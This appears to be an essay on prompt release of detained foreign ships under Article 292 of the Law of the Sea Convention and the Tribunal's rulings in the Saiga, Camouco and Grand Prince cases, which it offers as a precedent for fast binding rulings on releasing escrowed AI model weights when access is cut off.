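# Prompt release of ships at the law of the sea tribunal, as a precedent for fast binding rulings on escrowed AI model weights

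## Why ships are detained, and why states agreed to a fast way to free them

Prompt release is a procedure in the law of the sea that lets an international court order a country to free a foreign ship and its crew in exchange for a bond. The bond is money or a guarantee that replaces the ship as security while the local courts decide the underlying case. The procedure is based on Article 292 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention), a 1982 treaty that 169 states and the European Union had joined by mid-2024. Every application so far has gone to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg (the Tribunal), which has ruled three to five weeks after filing. The country holding the ship does not have to agree to the case. International courts can rarely rule this quickly and without such agreement, so the procedure is worth studying as a way to enforce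 a promise that one country will not lose its access to AI systems run from another.

### Who controls what at sea

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, called its flag state. Each flag state sets its own conditions for registration. A country is the coastal state for ships that pass or fish off its shore, and its powers weaken with distance. It has nearly as much control over its territorial sea, which reaches 12 nautical miles from the coast, as it has on land. The exclusive economic zone lies beyond the territorial sea and can extend to 200 nautical miles from the coast. In this zone the coastal state has "sovereign rights" for limited purposes, chiefly over fish and other natural resources. Foreign ships may sail through the zone, but they need the coastal state's permission to fish in it.

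The zone was one of the major innovations of the Convention, which states negotiated between 1973 and 1982. Before then, coastal states commonly claimed only 3 miles, and foreign fleets could work close inshore, according to Kaye's *Article 73 Handbook* (2024), a guide for the fisheries authorities of the Pacific islands. Newly independent countries resented this. In a May 1973 declaration, the ministers of the Organization of African Unity endorsed a 200-mile zone and noted that only a few states were then exploiting the sea's resources for their own people (United Nations, *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of the Sea-Bed*, 1973).

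*Prompt Release of Detained Foreign Vessels and Crews* (2005) quotes the legal scholar Bernard Oxman, who put the area that came under coastal states at a third of the marine environment. But a 1985 study by the UN's food agency, cited by Kaye, found that about 90 percent of the world's wild catch now came from waters under national jurisdiction. Foreign boats had to buy licences or move to poorer grounds on the high seas. Some stayed and fished without licences, and coastal states that had once policed a strip of inshore water now had to patrol hundreds of miles out.

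### From boarding to court

A fishing arrest usually begins when a warship or coast guard vessel signals a boat to stop, these days by radio. Officers go aboard and inspect the licence, logbooks, gear and hold. They don't need to suspect a violation, because Article 73 of the Convention allows boarding and inspection to ensure compliance with the coastal state's fisheries laws. Whether this power covers a fishing boat that is only crossing the zone is contested. Kaye thinks it must, because otherwise every poacher would claim to be in transit. To arrest a boat, however, the officers must reasonably believe that it has broken the law.

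The boat then goes to port, under its own master's command or with officers in control. The trip can take a while. In February 2002 Australia arrested the Russian-flagged *Volga* near Heard Island and the McDonald Islands, deep in the southern Indian Ocean, and brought it to Fremantle in Western Australia. In a 1999 drug case, the European Court of Human Rights excused Spain for taking 16 days to bring a ship's crew before a judge, because the arrest took place more than 5,500 kilometres from Spanish territory.

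In port, the matter becomes an ordinary domestic prosecution. The authorities typically charge the master and perhaps a few officers. States seldom prosecute deckhands, most of whom do not know exactly where the ship was or whether it was fishing illegally. If the court convicts, it can impose fines, and many countries' laws also allow it to order forfeiture (or confiscation), which transfers ownership of the ship to the state. The ship stays in port until the court rules, unless it is released earlier.

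The coastal state has good reason to hold the ship, because the owner and master usually live abroad and have little incentive to return for trial once it has sailed. The Convention also removes the most obvious means of pressure by forbidding prison sentences for fishing offences in the zone unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise, which they almost never have. The coastal state is left with fines and with holding the ship. According to Kaye, Australia also worried that the *Volga* would go straight back to the same remote waters, where patrols are extremely difficult.

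A detained ship earns its owner nothing, but the owner still has bills to pay. In 1976, delegates to the treaty negotiations gave the examples of an idle tanker that costs its owner a fortune and a fishing boat that misses most of its season. An acquittal a year later does not bring the season back, so a long detention can punish an owner whom no court has convicted. The crew may be worse off. When Guinea-Bissau detained the *Juno Trader* in 2004, its authorities kept the crew's passports, so people who faced no trial themselves could not go home.

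### The bargain in Article 73

Article 73 deals with both sets of interests in four short paragraphs. The first allows the coastal state to board, inspect and arrest ships and to bring judicial proceedings. The second requires it to release an arrested ship and crew promptly once the owner has posted a reasonable bond or other security. The third contains the ban on imprisonment, which also covers corporal punishment. The fourth requires the coastal state to notify the flag state promptly of the arrest and of any penalties. This duty matters more in practice than it seems to, because a flag state cannot respond to an arrest it has not heard about.

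Under the second paragraph, the coastal state gives up the ship in exchange for a bond, which it can hold just as firmly. If nobody returns for the trial, the state keeps the money. If the court imposes a smaller penalty than the bond was meant to cover, the state refunds the difference. In its *Monte Confurco* judgment of 2000, the Tribunal described the aim as reconciling the flag state's interest in a quick release with the detaining state's interest in getting the master into court and the penalty paid. The United States first suggested the bond in the negotiations. Kaye connects it with the ban on prison: few domestic legal systems give the accused a right to buy back seized property, but it is also rare for a crime to be punishable only by loss of money or property.

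Two similar duties cover pollution. Under Article 220, a coastal state that has stopped a ship over a suspected discharge must let it proceed once the ship has satisfied the agreed requirements for a bond or other financial security. Article 226 requires prompt release, subject to reasonable procedures such as bonding, if an investigation indicates a violation. Unlike the fisheries rule, Article 226 lets a state refuse release, or attach conditions to it, when the ship would pose an unreasonable threat of damage to the marine environment. A bond would not stop a leaking tanker from polluting wherever it went next.

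The bargain's weak point is that the Convention defines neither "prompt" nor "reasonable", and the state holding the ship is the first to apply those terms. That state can formally keep its promise to release the ship while setting a bond so high that the ship stays detained. Kaye writes that Australia did roughly this with the *Volga*, asking for an extremely high bond to reduce the chance that the owners could pay.

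### Why the promise needed a procedure

The usual routes to an international ruling were of little use for a ship detained in port. The flag state first needed a court whose authority the other side had accepted. At the United Nations' *61st Plenary meeting* (1976) on the law of the sea, the Turkish delegate observed that only a third of the states party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. Under general international law, the owner was also expected to exhaust the detaining state's own courts before any international case could begin, and by then the detention would already have done its damage.

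A broader argument for outside review was already some years old. A Dutch working paper in the United Nations committee's 1973 report argued that the further coastal states' rights extended into open water, the more international control was needed over how they used those rights. In the United Nations' *Working paper on the settlement of law of the sea disputes* (1974), nine states, including the Netherlands, Australia and the United States, listed arbitration, the court in The Hague and a new law of the sea tribunal as the possible forums for binding decisions.

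The arguments that bear most directly on ships were made over two days in April 1976. At the United Nations' *60th Plenary meeting* (1976), the Dutch delegate, speaking for the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg, said that disputes about the movement of vessels might call for urgent interim orders. An arbitral tribunal does not exist until someone appoints its members, so a permanent body had to be able to act in the meantime. The delegate added that a treaty could vary or drop the rule that local courts must be exhausted first, and that speed was a good practical reason to do so.

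That afternoon the American delegate went further and proposed that the owner or operator of a detained vessel should be able to seek its release directly, through a summary procedure. Poland objected to giving private parties general access to the tribunals, since a state's nationals might end up in litigation with a foreign government against their own government's wishes. The next morning, at the United Nations' *62nd Plenary meeting* (1976), Mauritius said that only a coastal state's own courts should judge disputes in its economic zone. It warned that compulsory procedures would invite neighbours to sue over every new measure, and called a general tribunal for the law of the sea a luxury. Trinidad and Tobago was more open to a new court but feared that it would be expensive and underused.

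Article 292 gives nearly all of them something. Only the flag state can apply, as Poland would have wanted, but it can let someone else, such as the ship's owner, apply on its behalf. (The *Volga*'s owners paid for and ran the case that Russia brought in 2002.) The court must deal with the application without delay and may decide only the question of release. Domestic courts still decide the merits, meaning what the ship did and what penalty it deserves. The detaining state cannot stop the case by refusing to agree on a forum, because the Tribunal is the default.

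The article provides a way to enforce the duties that Articles 73, 220 and 226 already impose, without creating a new right to release. This narrow scope probably explains much of why states accepted it. A state that would never let foreign judges decide whether its fishing laws were fair could let them decide whether a bond was too high. The United States, which had pressed for the bond and for direct access by owners, never ratified the treaty.

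### The Tribunal

The Tribunal began work in Hamburg in October 1996, two years after the Convention came into force. The member states elect its 21 judges, aiming for a fair spread across the world's regions. Unlike an arbitral panel, it exists between cases, which solves the Dutch delegate's problem of timing. ITLOS's short guide, *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, explains that the Tribunal's rules put applications for the release of ships and crews ahead of all its other work. The first case, in November 1997, concerned the *Saiga*, a small tanker that Guinea had arrested for refuelling fishing boats off its coast. The Tribunal gave judgment in three weeks. Nine of its first fifteen cases were applications for prompt release. Still, the worry about underuse had some basis. By November 2026 the Tribunal's list had reached only 37 cases, including requests for legal advice, and keeping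 a court ready to start at once costs money even when it has no cases.

### The same gap in a promise of AI access

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running the model means calculating with them. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Everyone else depends on a service that the developer, or the government with power over the developer, can switch off. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

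Suppose a treaty obliges one country (the provider state) to maintain access to such a model for another (the recipient state), and the recipient wants more assurance than the treaty alone gives. Escrow is one way to provide it. A neutral custodian holds a copy of the weights, or the keys to an encrypted copy, and hands them over only under agreed conditions. Software companies have long made similar arrangements for their source code, so that customers can keep a program running if the vendor fails. The event that entitles the recipient to the weights, or to their use, is the release trigger. The obvious trigger is a cutoff, which is the withdrawal or denial of the access that the treaty promised.

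The two governments will describe the same event differently. The recipient will report a cutoff, and the provider will reply that there was a technical fault, that a bill went unpaid, or that it withdrew the model because the model was dangerous, much as a state might justify holding a leaking tanker. If the custodian must wait for the provider to concede, the escrow fails just when it is needed. If the recipient's word is enough, no sensible developer will deposit anything. Someone other than the two parties has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and soon enough to help a country whose hospitals or tax office may have stopped working on the first day. Negotiators faced a similar problem in 1976, because nobody could rule quickly that a state had broken its duty to release a ship. Nobody appears to have compared the two problems in print before.

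## Who can bring a case, and why the detaining state cannot block it

A prompt release case begins with a written application to the Registrar, the Tribunal's chief administrative officer. The first two paragraphs of Article 292 set the conditions for filing and leave the state holding the ship few ways to stop the case. Their hardest test came in ITLOS's *The "Grand Prince" Case (Belize v. France)* (2001), a judgment about a fishing boat whose nationality the judges could not establish. (ITLOS is the Tribunal's usual abbreviation.)

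### From detention to filing

Both the flag state and the detaining state must be parties to the Convention, and the detaining state's authorities must be holding the ship. The flag state must allege that they have broken one of the Convention's rules on release against a bond. An allegation is enough to start the case, and the judges test it later, but it must concern a duty to release. After France arrested the Panamanian longliner *Camouco* in 1999, Panama also complained that France had notified it late, had in effect locked up the master, and had interfered with freedom of navigation. The Tribunal declined to rule on any of these additional complaints in *The "Camouco" Case (Panama v. France)* (ITLOS, 2000).

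The two governments have ten days from the detention to agree on a court. If they do not, the flag state can take the case to the Tribunal or to a court that the detaining state has accepted under Article 287, which lets each state declare in advance which forum it prefers for disputes about the Convention. If the detaining state has chosen the International Court of Justice, for example, the flag state can still go to the Tribunal instead.

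A detaining state gains very little by refusing to discuss the matter, because the case can go to the tribunal in Hamburg after ten days without agreement. Many arrests happen so far from port that the delay may not be noticeable. The *Grand Prince* took two weeks to reach the French island of Réunion under naval escort. If the ten days run from the boarding, they had expired before the ship docked.

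### Consent given once

For ordinary disputes, both states must have chosen the Tribunal. ITLOS's *A Guide to Proceedings before the International Tribunal* (2021) lists the usual ways they do so: both declare for it under Article 287, they sign a special agreement to go there, or they are parties to another treaty that gives it jurisdiction. The guide names prompt release as one of two urgent procedures that do not require this choice. (The other is a request for provisional measures, meaning binding interim orders, while the parties are still setting up an arbitral tribunal.) Trevisanut (2017), in *Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels*, calls this a "residual compulsory jurisdiction". It is residual because the Tribunal steps in only where the parties have not agreed on another forum.

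The procedure is compulsory, but it rests on the consent a state gives when it joins the Convention. A state cannot join and leave out Article 292, because the Convention forbids reservations except where it expressly allows them. Withdrawing from the Convention takes a year's notice, so a state cannot withdraw in time to escape a case that will be over in about a month. It also cannot block the case by staying away from the hearing, because the Tribunal's Statute lets the side that does appear ask the judges to continue and decide.

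Objections from the detaining state do not stop the timetable. A week after the Tribunal received the application for the *Grand Prince*, France asked it to reject the application by a simple order, without a public hearing. The judges replied that France's points needed a full examination, kept the hearing dates their president had already fixed, and heard the objections with the rest of the case.

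The timing of the consent matters more than its form. In early 2001 France was holding the ship in Réunion, had a conviction from a local court and had no reason to involve foreign judges. It would hardly have agreed to a hearing then, but it had already done so by ratifying the Convention in 1996. A treaty on AI access would also need to secure consent before a dispute arises. A provider state might accept a release procedure while negotiating the whole bargain, but it would have strong reason to refuse one after cutting a recipient off.

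These rules do not bind states outside the Convention, such as the United States. If the US Coast Guard arrests a foreign fishing boat, the flag state cannot bring the United States before the Tribunal under Article 292, however unreasonable the bond. Nor can the United States apply for the release of an American ship held by a party to the Convention. The Tribunal can hear cases involving outsiders under a separate agreement that gives it jurisdiction, but only if all the parties to the case accept that agreement, so fresh consent is again needed. This is a serious limit for AI access, because several of the leading developers are based in the United States, and a procedure copied from Article 292 would not bind a provider state that had not joined.

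### Late applications and unfinished local cases

France raised two further objections in the *Camouco* case, and the Tribunal rejected both. A French frigate had boarded the ship on 28 September 1999 off the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean. On 8 October a court in Réunion set a bond of 20 million francs. The owner and master asked the same court to lower it, and appealed when it refused in mid-December. Their appeal was still pending when the Tribunal received Panama's application on 17 January 2000, 111 days after the arrest.

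France argued that this was too late, because a procedure for "prompt" release implied urgency on both sides and Panama had done nothing for three months. Panama answered that Article 292 has no deadline and that it had learned definitively of the bond only from the December ruling. The Tribunal rejected France's argument. The duty to be prompt falls on the state that must release the ship, and the ten-day period exists only so that the parties can agree on a forum.

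This reading protects owners who first try to settle locally, and flag states that hear of an arrest late. It also lets an owner delay a claim, even though the Tribunal gives these cases priority. In the *Juno Trader* case of 2004, Judges Mensah and Wolfrum wrote that flag states and shipowners also have a duty to act promptly. The Tribunal has still not set a deadline.

France's other objection was that an appeal was still pending in Réunion, where the owner was asking the court for exactly what Panama was asking of the tribunal in Hamburg. Article 295 of the Convention preserves the general rule that owners must exhaust the local courts first. France weakened its objection by conceding that Article 292 does not strictly require this.

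In the *Camouco* case, the Tribunal held that it would not be logical to read a requirement to exhaust local remedies into Article 292. A flag state may apply within days of an arrest, and almost no one can exhaust a country's courts in that time. The judges called prompt release "an independent remedy and not an appeal against a decision of a national court". This also helps the detaining state, because its own prosecution continues after the ship has left. The judges cut the bond to 8 million francs three weeks after Panama filed.

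A flag state seeking prompt release under Article 292 saves time because it does not have to argue about whether claims must go through local courts first. That argument did arise in a recent case on the merits. In August 2022 Equatorial Guinea seized the *Heroic Idun*, a very large oil tanker flying the flag of the Marshall Islands, and in April 2023 the two states agreed to put the lawfulness of the arrest before a special chamber of the Tribunal. Equatorial Guinea objected that the claims for injury to the crew had to go through its local courts first. The chamber unanimously rejected the objection, as ITLOS's *Special Chamber Delivers Its Judgment* (2026) records, but its judgment came more than three years after the agreement. Not all of the extra time was due to the local remedies objection, because the chamber had far more to decide than a prompt release case involves, including compensation.

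### Private lawyers, acting for a state

A lawyer working for the shipowner often writes the application and argues the case "on behalf of" the flag state. Under Article 110 of ITLOS's *Rules of the Tribunal* (2021), a state can notify the Tribunal at any time, even before any of its ships is detained, which of its officials may authorise applications and which people may file them. It can also name an office to receive notices and the fastest way to reach it. The state can change or withdraw this information later.

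Whoever files must attach the flag state's authorisation, unless the Tribunal already has it, and show that they are the person it names. They must also certify that the flag state has received a copy of the application and supporting documents. The authorisation typically comes from a foreign minister, justice minister or attorney general, and the Tribunal provides a model form.

Panama's foreign minister authorised two private lawyers for the *Camouco* case, one from the Brussels and Burgos bars and the other from the Réunion bar. In the *Grand Prince* case, the attorney general of Belize faxed the Tribunal an authorisation for a lawyer from Vigo, a Spanish fishing port. The Tribunal received the application, also by fax, five days after the authorisation. Some of these lawyers became specialists. *Flags of Convenience* (2004), an article in the *San Diego International Law Journal*, quotes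 the lawyer who had represented Panama in *Camouco* speaking as counsel for the Seychelles in *Monte Confurco*.

The arrangement spares a small state much of the work. Its foreign ministry does not have to find or pay specialists in the law of the sea, or draft anything. The person who does the work answers to an owner who loses money every day, and so has reason to move quickly. But the arrangement speeds up only the steps after authorisation; France, for example, had already held the *Grand Prince* for 85 days when the application arrived.

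The political effect is probably just as important. A government may hesitate to sue France over a boat it has barely heard of. Signing a letter is much easier, and the government can tell the other side that it is merely letting a private party defend itself. Belize's ship registry told a French consul almost exactly that. The state still keeps a veto, because no case can be brought without its signature. This meets Poland's 1976 objection to letting owners sue on their own.

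The weakness is that a state can let people it knows little about act in its name. Some countries offer flags of convenience, registering ships for foreign owners who have almost no other connection with them. When the judges asked who really owned the *Grand Prince*, the lawyer acting for Belize named the Paik Commercial Corporation of Belize City. That company had bought the ship in March 2000 from another company at the same street address. A certificate from 1999 listed a Spanish owner near Vigo, and France said it did not know who the actual owners were.

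### The *Grand Prince*

The *Grand Prince* left Durban in December 2000 with a Spanish master and a crew from Spain and Chile. On 26 December a French frigate boarded it near the Kerguelen Islands and found about 18 tonnes of toothfish, a valuable deep-water species. The master later admitted to fishing there illegally, but said he had started only that day. Belize had given the ship a provisional registration document that was due to expire on 29 December, and the owners planned to move the ship to the Brazilian register.

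On 4 January 2001 Belize's foreign ministry wrote to the French embassy in El Salvador, confirming that the ship had been on its register. The ministry added that this was the ship's second reported violation and that Belize was punishing it by "de-registration effective today".

Meanwhile, a court in Réunion set a bond of 11.4 million francs for the ship's release. Eleven days later, another court there convicted the master and ordered the ship confiscated immediately, regardless of any appeal. The owners then offered a bank guarantee for the full bond. The first court replied that it no longer had the power to return the ship, and the owners turned to the tribunal in Hamburg.

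Belize then gave a confusing account of whether the ship was still registered there. On 26 March, five days after the application, its registry told the French consul that it had been cancelling the registration when the owners asked for a chance to defend themselves before the Tribunal. The registry had thought this fair, and would decide whether to enforce the cancellation once it knew the result. On 30 March it certified that, although the registration document had expired, it "still considered" the ship registered in Belize until the court case was over.

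France submitted the January letter to the Tribunal but did not argue that Belize had ceased to be the flag state. It mainly argued that the confiscation left nothing to release. The Tribunal raised the question of nationality on its own initiative, because a court must be satisfied that it has jurisdiction whether or not the parties dispute it.

The majority treated nationality as a fact that Belize had to prove. The only document that Belize had issued under its shipping law had expired. According to the January letter, de-registration took effect that day, so it could not depend on a later condition. The registry's two letters dated from after the application and referred to no entry in the register. In the majority's view, the claim that Belize still considered the ship registered contained "an element of fiction". The judges considered asking for clarification but decided against it,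 because the dispute was only about the documents' legal effect. On 20 April 2001, 30 days after the application, they held by 12 votes to 9 that they had no jurisdiction.

The majority included Judge Laing, a national of Belize. It also included a judge France had chosen for the case, as a party may when no judge of its nationality is on the bench. Without that judge's vote, the result would have been 11 to 9.

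In a joint opinion, the nine dissenting judges (Caminos, Marotta Rangel and colleagues, 2001, *Dissenting Opinion*) accepted that the Tribunal may check its own jurisdiction, but pointed out that in three earlier cases it had not questioned a flag that the other side had left unchallenged. They read the January letter as describing a cancellation in progress, which Belize had later suspended, and noted that France's representative had acknowledged the suspension at the hearing. The French criminal court had described the ship as Belizean more than two weeks after the letter. The Tribunal had also accepted a ship's nationality in its 1999 judgment on the merits of the *Saiga* case, even though the ship's provisional certificate had expired.

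The wording of the January letter supports the majority, but the dissenters are more persuasive about how to handle contradictory papers. The Rules allowed the Tribunal to ask Belize for an extract from its register. Belize had been sending faxes to the Tribunal in Hamburg since the middle of March, and one more might well have settled the question either way without delaying the case by more than a few days.

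Caminos and colleagues also questioned the majority's assumption that the applicant must still be the flag state when it files, since the test could equally be whether it was the flag state at the time of the arrest. Under the majority's rule, a state that strikes a ship off its register for poaching loses the right to seek the ship's release. The dissenters worried that the ruling condoned states escaping their duties towards a ship by deregistering it. Deregistration is aimed at the owner, but the crew lose the only state that could apply on their behalf.

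Others were delighted with the outcome, including Greenpeace, which had chased the *Grand Prince* in the Southern Ocean. In a statement carried by Just Food, a food industry news site, Greenpeace called the ship a "notorious pirate fishing vessel". The majority dismissed Belize's case because Belize had announced the penalty, but also gave it some credit for its efforts against illegal fishing.

An AI access treaty would name each recipient state as a party, so the state's identity should seldom be in doubt. It might be unclear whether a claim had the state's authority if one ministry authorised it while another told the provider that the matter was closed.

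### Whether a state can opt out

The dismissal left unanswered one of France's arguments, which could have blocked many other cases. The Convention exempts some disputes from compulsory settlement. Under Article 297, a coastal state need not accept outside judgment on how it uses its sovereign rights over fish in its economic zone. Article 298 also lets a state exclude, by declaration, disputes over military activities and over law enforcement connected with those rights. France had made a declaration about law enforcement when it ratified the Convention. In 2001 it argued that Belize was really challenging France's right to confiscate fishing boats, and that its declaration excluded such a dispute from the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

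The Convention's structure gives France some support. A declaration under Article 298 excludes procedures in section 2 of the Convention's part on disputes, and Article 292 is in that section. Arresting a fishing boat is plainly law enforcement. It is also hard to argue that a court leaves the coastal state's fisheries powers untouched when it orders the release of a boat the state has already confiscated.

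The arguments on the other side are stronger. Articles 297 and 298 apply to "disputes", whereas Article 292 refers to an "application" on "the question of release". Trevisanut argues that prompt release cases need not stem from a dispute, and the Tribunal's Statute also mentions disputes and applications separately. A more practical argument is that the release duty in Article 73 concerns only ships arrested under fisheries laws. If a declaration about fisheries enforcement covered those arrests, any coastal state could promise to release ships on bond and then exempt itself from the one procedure that enforces the promise.

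France's conduct supports the same conclusion. Its declaration was already in force during the *Camouco* case, in which it did not contest the Tribunal's jurisdiction. The Tribunal accepted the case, and it says it must check its jurisdiction even when nobody objects. In 2001 France said that the application was about something other than prompt release, but did not claim that its declaration covered every application for prompt release.

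The Tribunal has not explicitly ruled on whether opt-outs apply to applications for prompt release. The exception for military activities was disputed in 2019, in a case over three Ukrainian naval vessels that Russia had seized, but Ukraine had asked for provisional measures, not prompt release. Anyone drafting a similar procedure for AI access could remove the doubt by stating whether opt-outs apply to applications for release. A provider state will almost certainly seek an exception for national security, and a broad one would cover nearly any cutoff.

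## The one question the judges decide, and how much proof they ask for

A state that cannot opt out of prompt release can still claim that it arrested the ship for a reason the release rules do not cover. Guinea made this claim in the Tribunal's first case, over the tanker *Saiga*. The Tribunal ordered the ship's release on 4 December 1997, but nine of the 21 judges dissented, including the president and the vice-president. They disagreed with the majority about how much a flag state must prove, and accused the majority of settling questions that belonged to a later case.

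### Release without a verdict

Article 292(3) requires the court to "deal only with the question of release, without prejudice to the merits" of any domestic case against the ship, its owner or its crew. Under Article 113 of the Tribunal's Rules, the judges determine whether the flag state's allegation of a breach is "well-founded". If so, they order the release and set the bond; otherwise, they dismiss the application and the detaining state keeps the ship.

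The judges therefore do not decide whether the master committed an offence, whether the arrest was lawful, whether the boarding party used too much force, or whether anyone deserves compensation. In ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" Case (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (1997), they also declined to consider who owned the tanker. Guinea had questioned the ownership but did not dispute that the ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

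The hearing ranged more widely. The *Saiga*'s second officer testified that bullet fragments had hit his arm during the arrest, as ITLOS's *Hearings Concluded in the M/V "SAIGA" Case* (1997) reports. The judgment mentions injuries to at least two crew members but draws no conclusion from them. But the Tribunal refused to hear one witness because it considered incidents involving other ships irrelevant, according to *The M/V "Saiga" (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (1998), a case report published by the American Society of International Law.

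The ruling on release and the bond binds both states, but the detaining state's courts can disregard any finding of fact or law that the judges made in reaching it. The majority in the *Saiga* case said the judges could consider parts of the merits when necessary, provided they did so with restraint. The dissenters thought the majority had shown very little restraint.

### A tanker among fishing boats

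The *Saiga* sold fuel to ships at sea, a trade known as bunkering. It left Dakar, Senegal, on 24 October 1997 with about 5,400 tonnes of gas oil. Three days later it refuelled three fishing boats about 22 nautical miles from the Guinean island of Alcatraz, then sailed south out of Guinea's economic zone. Guinean patrol boats attacked and arrested it there on the morning of 28 October, according to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999). They took it to Conakry, the Guinean capital, where the authorities detained the master and unloaded the cargo. On 11 November a London law firm acting for Saint Vincent faxed Guinea's foreign minister to ask for the ship's release. It received no answer and filed the application two days later.

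Saint Vincent at first invoked the Convention's release rules for both fisheries and pollution arrests, but did not pursue the pollution argument. That left Article 73, which covers fisheries, although the *Saiga* was not a fishing boat. Guinea had to release the ship on bond if it had made the arrest to enforce fishing rules, but the Convention did not expressly require release if the arrest was to enforce customs law.

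This put both governments in an odd position. Saint Vincent had to argue that Guinea could regulate refuelling under its fisheries powers, which came close to defending the arrest. Its counsel suggested that small boats able to refuel at sea could stay out longer and catch more, so a coastal state might control refuelling to protect its fish stocks. Counsel also told the judges that, as far as counsel knew, Guinea had passed no law on refuelling in its economic zone.

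Guinea refused to rely on Article 73 as the legal basis for the arrest. It insisted that the *Saiga* was smuggling, and said that customs duties on petroleum products brought in 37 percent of its national revenue. It claimed that the refuelling had taken place in its contiguous zone, a belt reaching 24 miles from the coast in which a state may enforce its customs laws. It also claimed a right of hot pursuit, which lets a state chase a ship out of its waters and arrest it beyond them. Finally, Guinea cited a United Nations embargo on oil for Sierra Leone, but the judges did not accept this justification because Guinea itself said it had been chasing the ship for breaking Guinean law.

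Saint Vincent's fallback argument was that it would be strange if a flag state could use the fast procedure when the Convention permitted a detention but not when the Convention forbade it. The 1998 case report traces the argument, almost word for word, to a conference paper that Tullio Treves presented in 1995. By 1997 Treves was one of the judges, and he voted with the majority, which did not rule on the argument because it found for Saint Vincent under Article 73.

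### How the majority got to fisheries

The majority began by setting a low standard of proof, because another court might later hear the full merits and a prompt release case leaves little time. It would ask whether the allegations were "arguable" or "of a sufficiently plausible character" for the Tribunal to rely on them for present purposes.

It then asked whether rules on refuelling fishing boats could count as fisheries rules. Refuelling serves whatever the refuelled ship is doing, and a 1989 treaty against driftnets in the South Pacific treats supplying fuel to driftnet boats as part of driftnet fishing. Guinea-Bissau also requires its fishing ministry's permission for operations connected with fishing. But refuelling might instead be part of the freedom of navigation, and the Convention's list of matters that fisheries laws may cover does not mention it. The majority said it did not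 have to choose, because it was enough that Saint Vincent's view was arguable.

The majority then connected Guinea's own law with fishing. A Guinean code of 1995 defined fishing to include supplying fishing vessels at sea, and a fuel law of 1994 made it an offence for licensed fishing boats to refuel by unauthorised means. In their report on the arrest, the customs officers cited Article 40 of Guinea's Maritime Code, which sets out the country's rights in its economic zone, and complained of a tanker's "illicit presence" there. The majority took this as a sign that Guinea had been protecting its rights in the zone, and reasoned that these had to be its rights over fish because the *Saiga* had refuelled fishing boats.

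Guinea's claim of hot pursuit did not meet even the low standard. The tanker's log showed that it had refuelled the boats between 4 a.m. and 1.50 p.m. on 27 October. According to the officers' report, the patrol boats first picked up the tanker on radar at 4 a.m. on the 28th, when it was already well outside the contiguous zone. The majority accepted that the refuelling probably took place inside that zone, but a chase that started a day later could not justify the arrest.

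The Tribunal then said that it was not called upon to decide whether the arrest was legitimate. Ten paragraphs later, the majority explained why it preferred the fisheries classification to Guinea's own. If this was a customs arrest, it was "very arguable" that Guinea had acted unlawfully from the start, whereas if it was a fisheries arrest, the judges could assume that Guinea had believed it was within its rights. The majority held that the Tribunal had to choose the classification that avoided implying a violation of international law.

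The tribunal gave Guinea a stronger justification for detaining the *Saiga* than Guinea itself had offered, but still ordered it to release the ship and crew. The release was against a security of $400,000, in addition to the cargo Guinea had already unloaded.

### No bond needed first

Guinea had another defence, which did not depend on classification. Article 73 requires release "upon the posting" of a bond, and nobody had posted or offered one, so Guinea argued that it could not have broken a duty that had not yet arisen.

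The majority held that a flag state can apply before anyone has posted a bond. The duty to act promptly matters in its own right, and a detaining state can breach it when posting a bond has been impossible, when its authorities have rejected one, when its law does not provide for one, or when the amount demanded is allegedly unreasonable. The majority did not hold Saint Vincent responsible for the missing bond, because Guinea had not notified it of the arrest and had refused to discuss a bond, even though a representative of the ship's operating company had travelled to Conakry.

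The majority rejected Guinea's reading, which would have let a state escape the procedure by never naming a bond amount. They still required a bond before the ship left, and refused Saint Vincent's request for release with no bond or only a symbolic one. If a treaty on AI access required a payment or undertaking from the recipient state, it would need a similar rule so that a provider state could not block a claim by declining to say what it wanted.

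### Whether the majority decided the merits under another name

All 21 judges agreed that the Tribunal had jurisdiction. They split 12 to 9 on every question after that, with no visible pattern by region. President Thomas Mensah, who had voted against the release, read the judgment aloud in Hamburg's city hall. The minority judges wrote four opinions and largely endorsed one another's.

They objected first to the standard of proof. A court can reasonably act on a plausible claim when it will examine the claim properly later, as it does with provisional measures. But after a judgment on prompt release, no court will later decide whether the detaining state had to release the ship. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Anderson* (Anderson, 1997) pointed out that the low standard was borrowed from the *Ambatielos* case of 1953. In that case, the International Court of Justice was defining its role in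 relation to an arbitration commission. The *Saiga* case had no such commission to complete the decision.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wolfrum and Judge Yamamoto* (1997), the two judges also wrote that the "arguable" standard contradicted the Tribunal's own Rules, which require a finding that the allegation is well-founded. They wrote that, in practice, the low standard let the flag state decide how to characterise the coastal state's actions.

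The dissenters said the evidence showed that this was a customs case. The charges came from a law against unauthorised import and distribution of fuel, the customs code and the penal code's provisions on smuggling. Anderson noted that Guinea could apparently have brought the same charges if the *Saiga* had refuelled a merchant ship. Mensah (1997) observed in *Dissenting Opinion of President Mensah* that Guinea has a fisheries ministry with its own enforcement officers, and that none of them took part in the arrest or in anything that followed. Article 40 of the Maritime Code creates no offence, so nobody could have violated it. Mensah thought the officers had cited it only to show where the offences took place.

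Guinea's 1995 fishing code was even weaker evidence. Neither government had cited it, according to *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Park, Nelson, Chandrasekhara Rao, Vukas and Ndiaye* (1997). The majority found the law itself and used it to explain the arrest, although Guinea had given a different explanation.

The most serious charge was about how the majority chose between the two classifications. It preferred the fisheries label because the customs label would probably make the arrest illegal, so it must have formed a view on legality, even though it had said it was not ruling on that or on whether refuelling counts as fishing. Mensah thought it had also implied that a coastal state may lawfully treat refuelling as a fisheries matter, a question that matters greatly to shipping and that the parties had not put in issue. Park and colleagues wrote that the Tribunal could not be a better guardian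 of Guinea's interests than Guinea. Anderson thought the attempt to avoid a finding against Guinea failed anyway, because a state that fails to release a ship when Article 73 requires it has also broken the Convention.

These complaints are consistent because they concern different questions. One is that the majority asked for too little proof that Guinea had a duty to release the ship, which was the question it had to answer. The other is that the majority relied on a view about whether the arrest was lawful, which it had said it would not decide.

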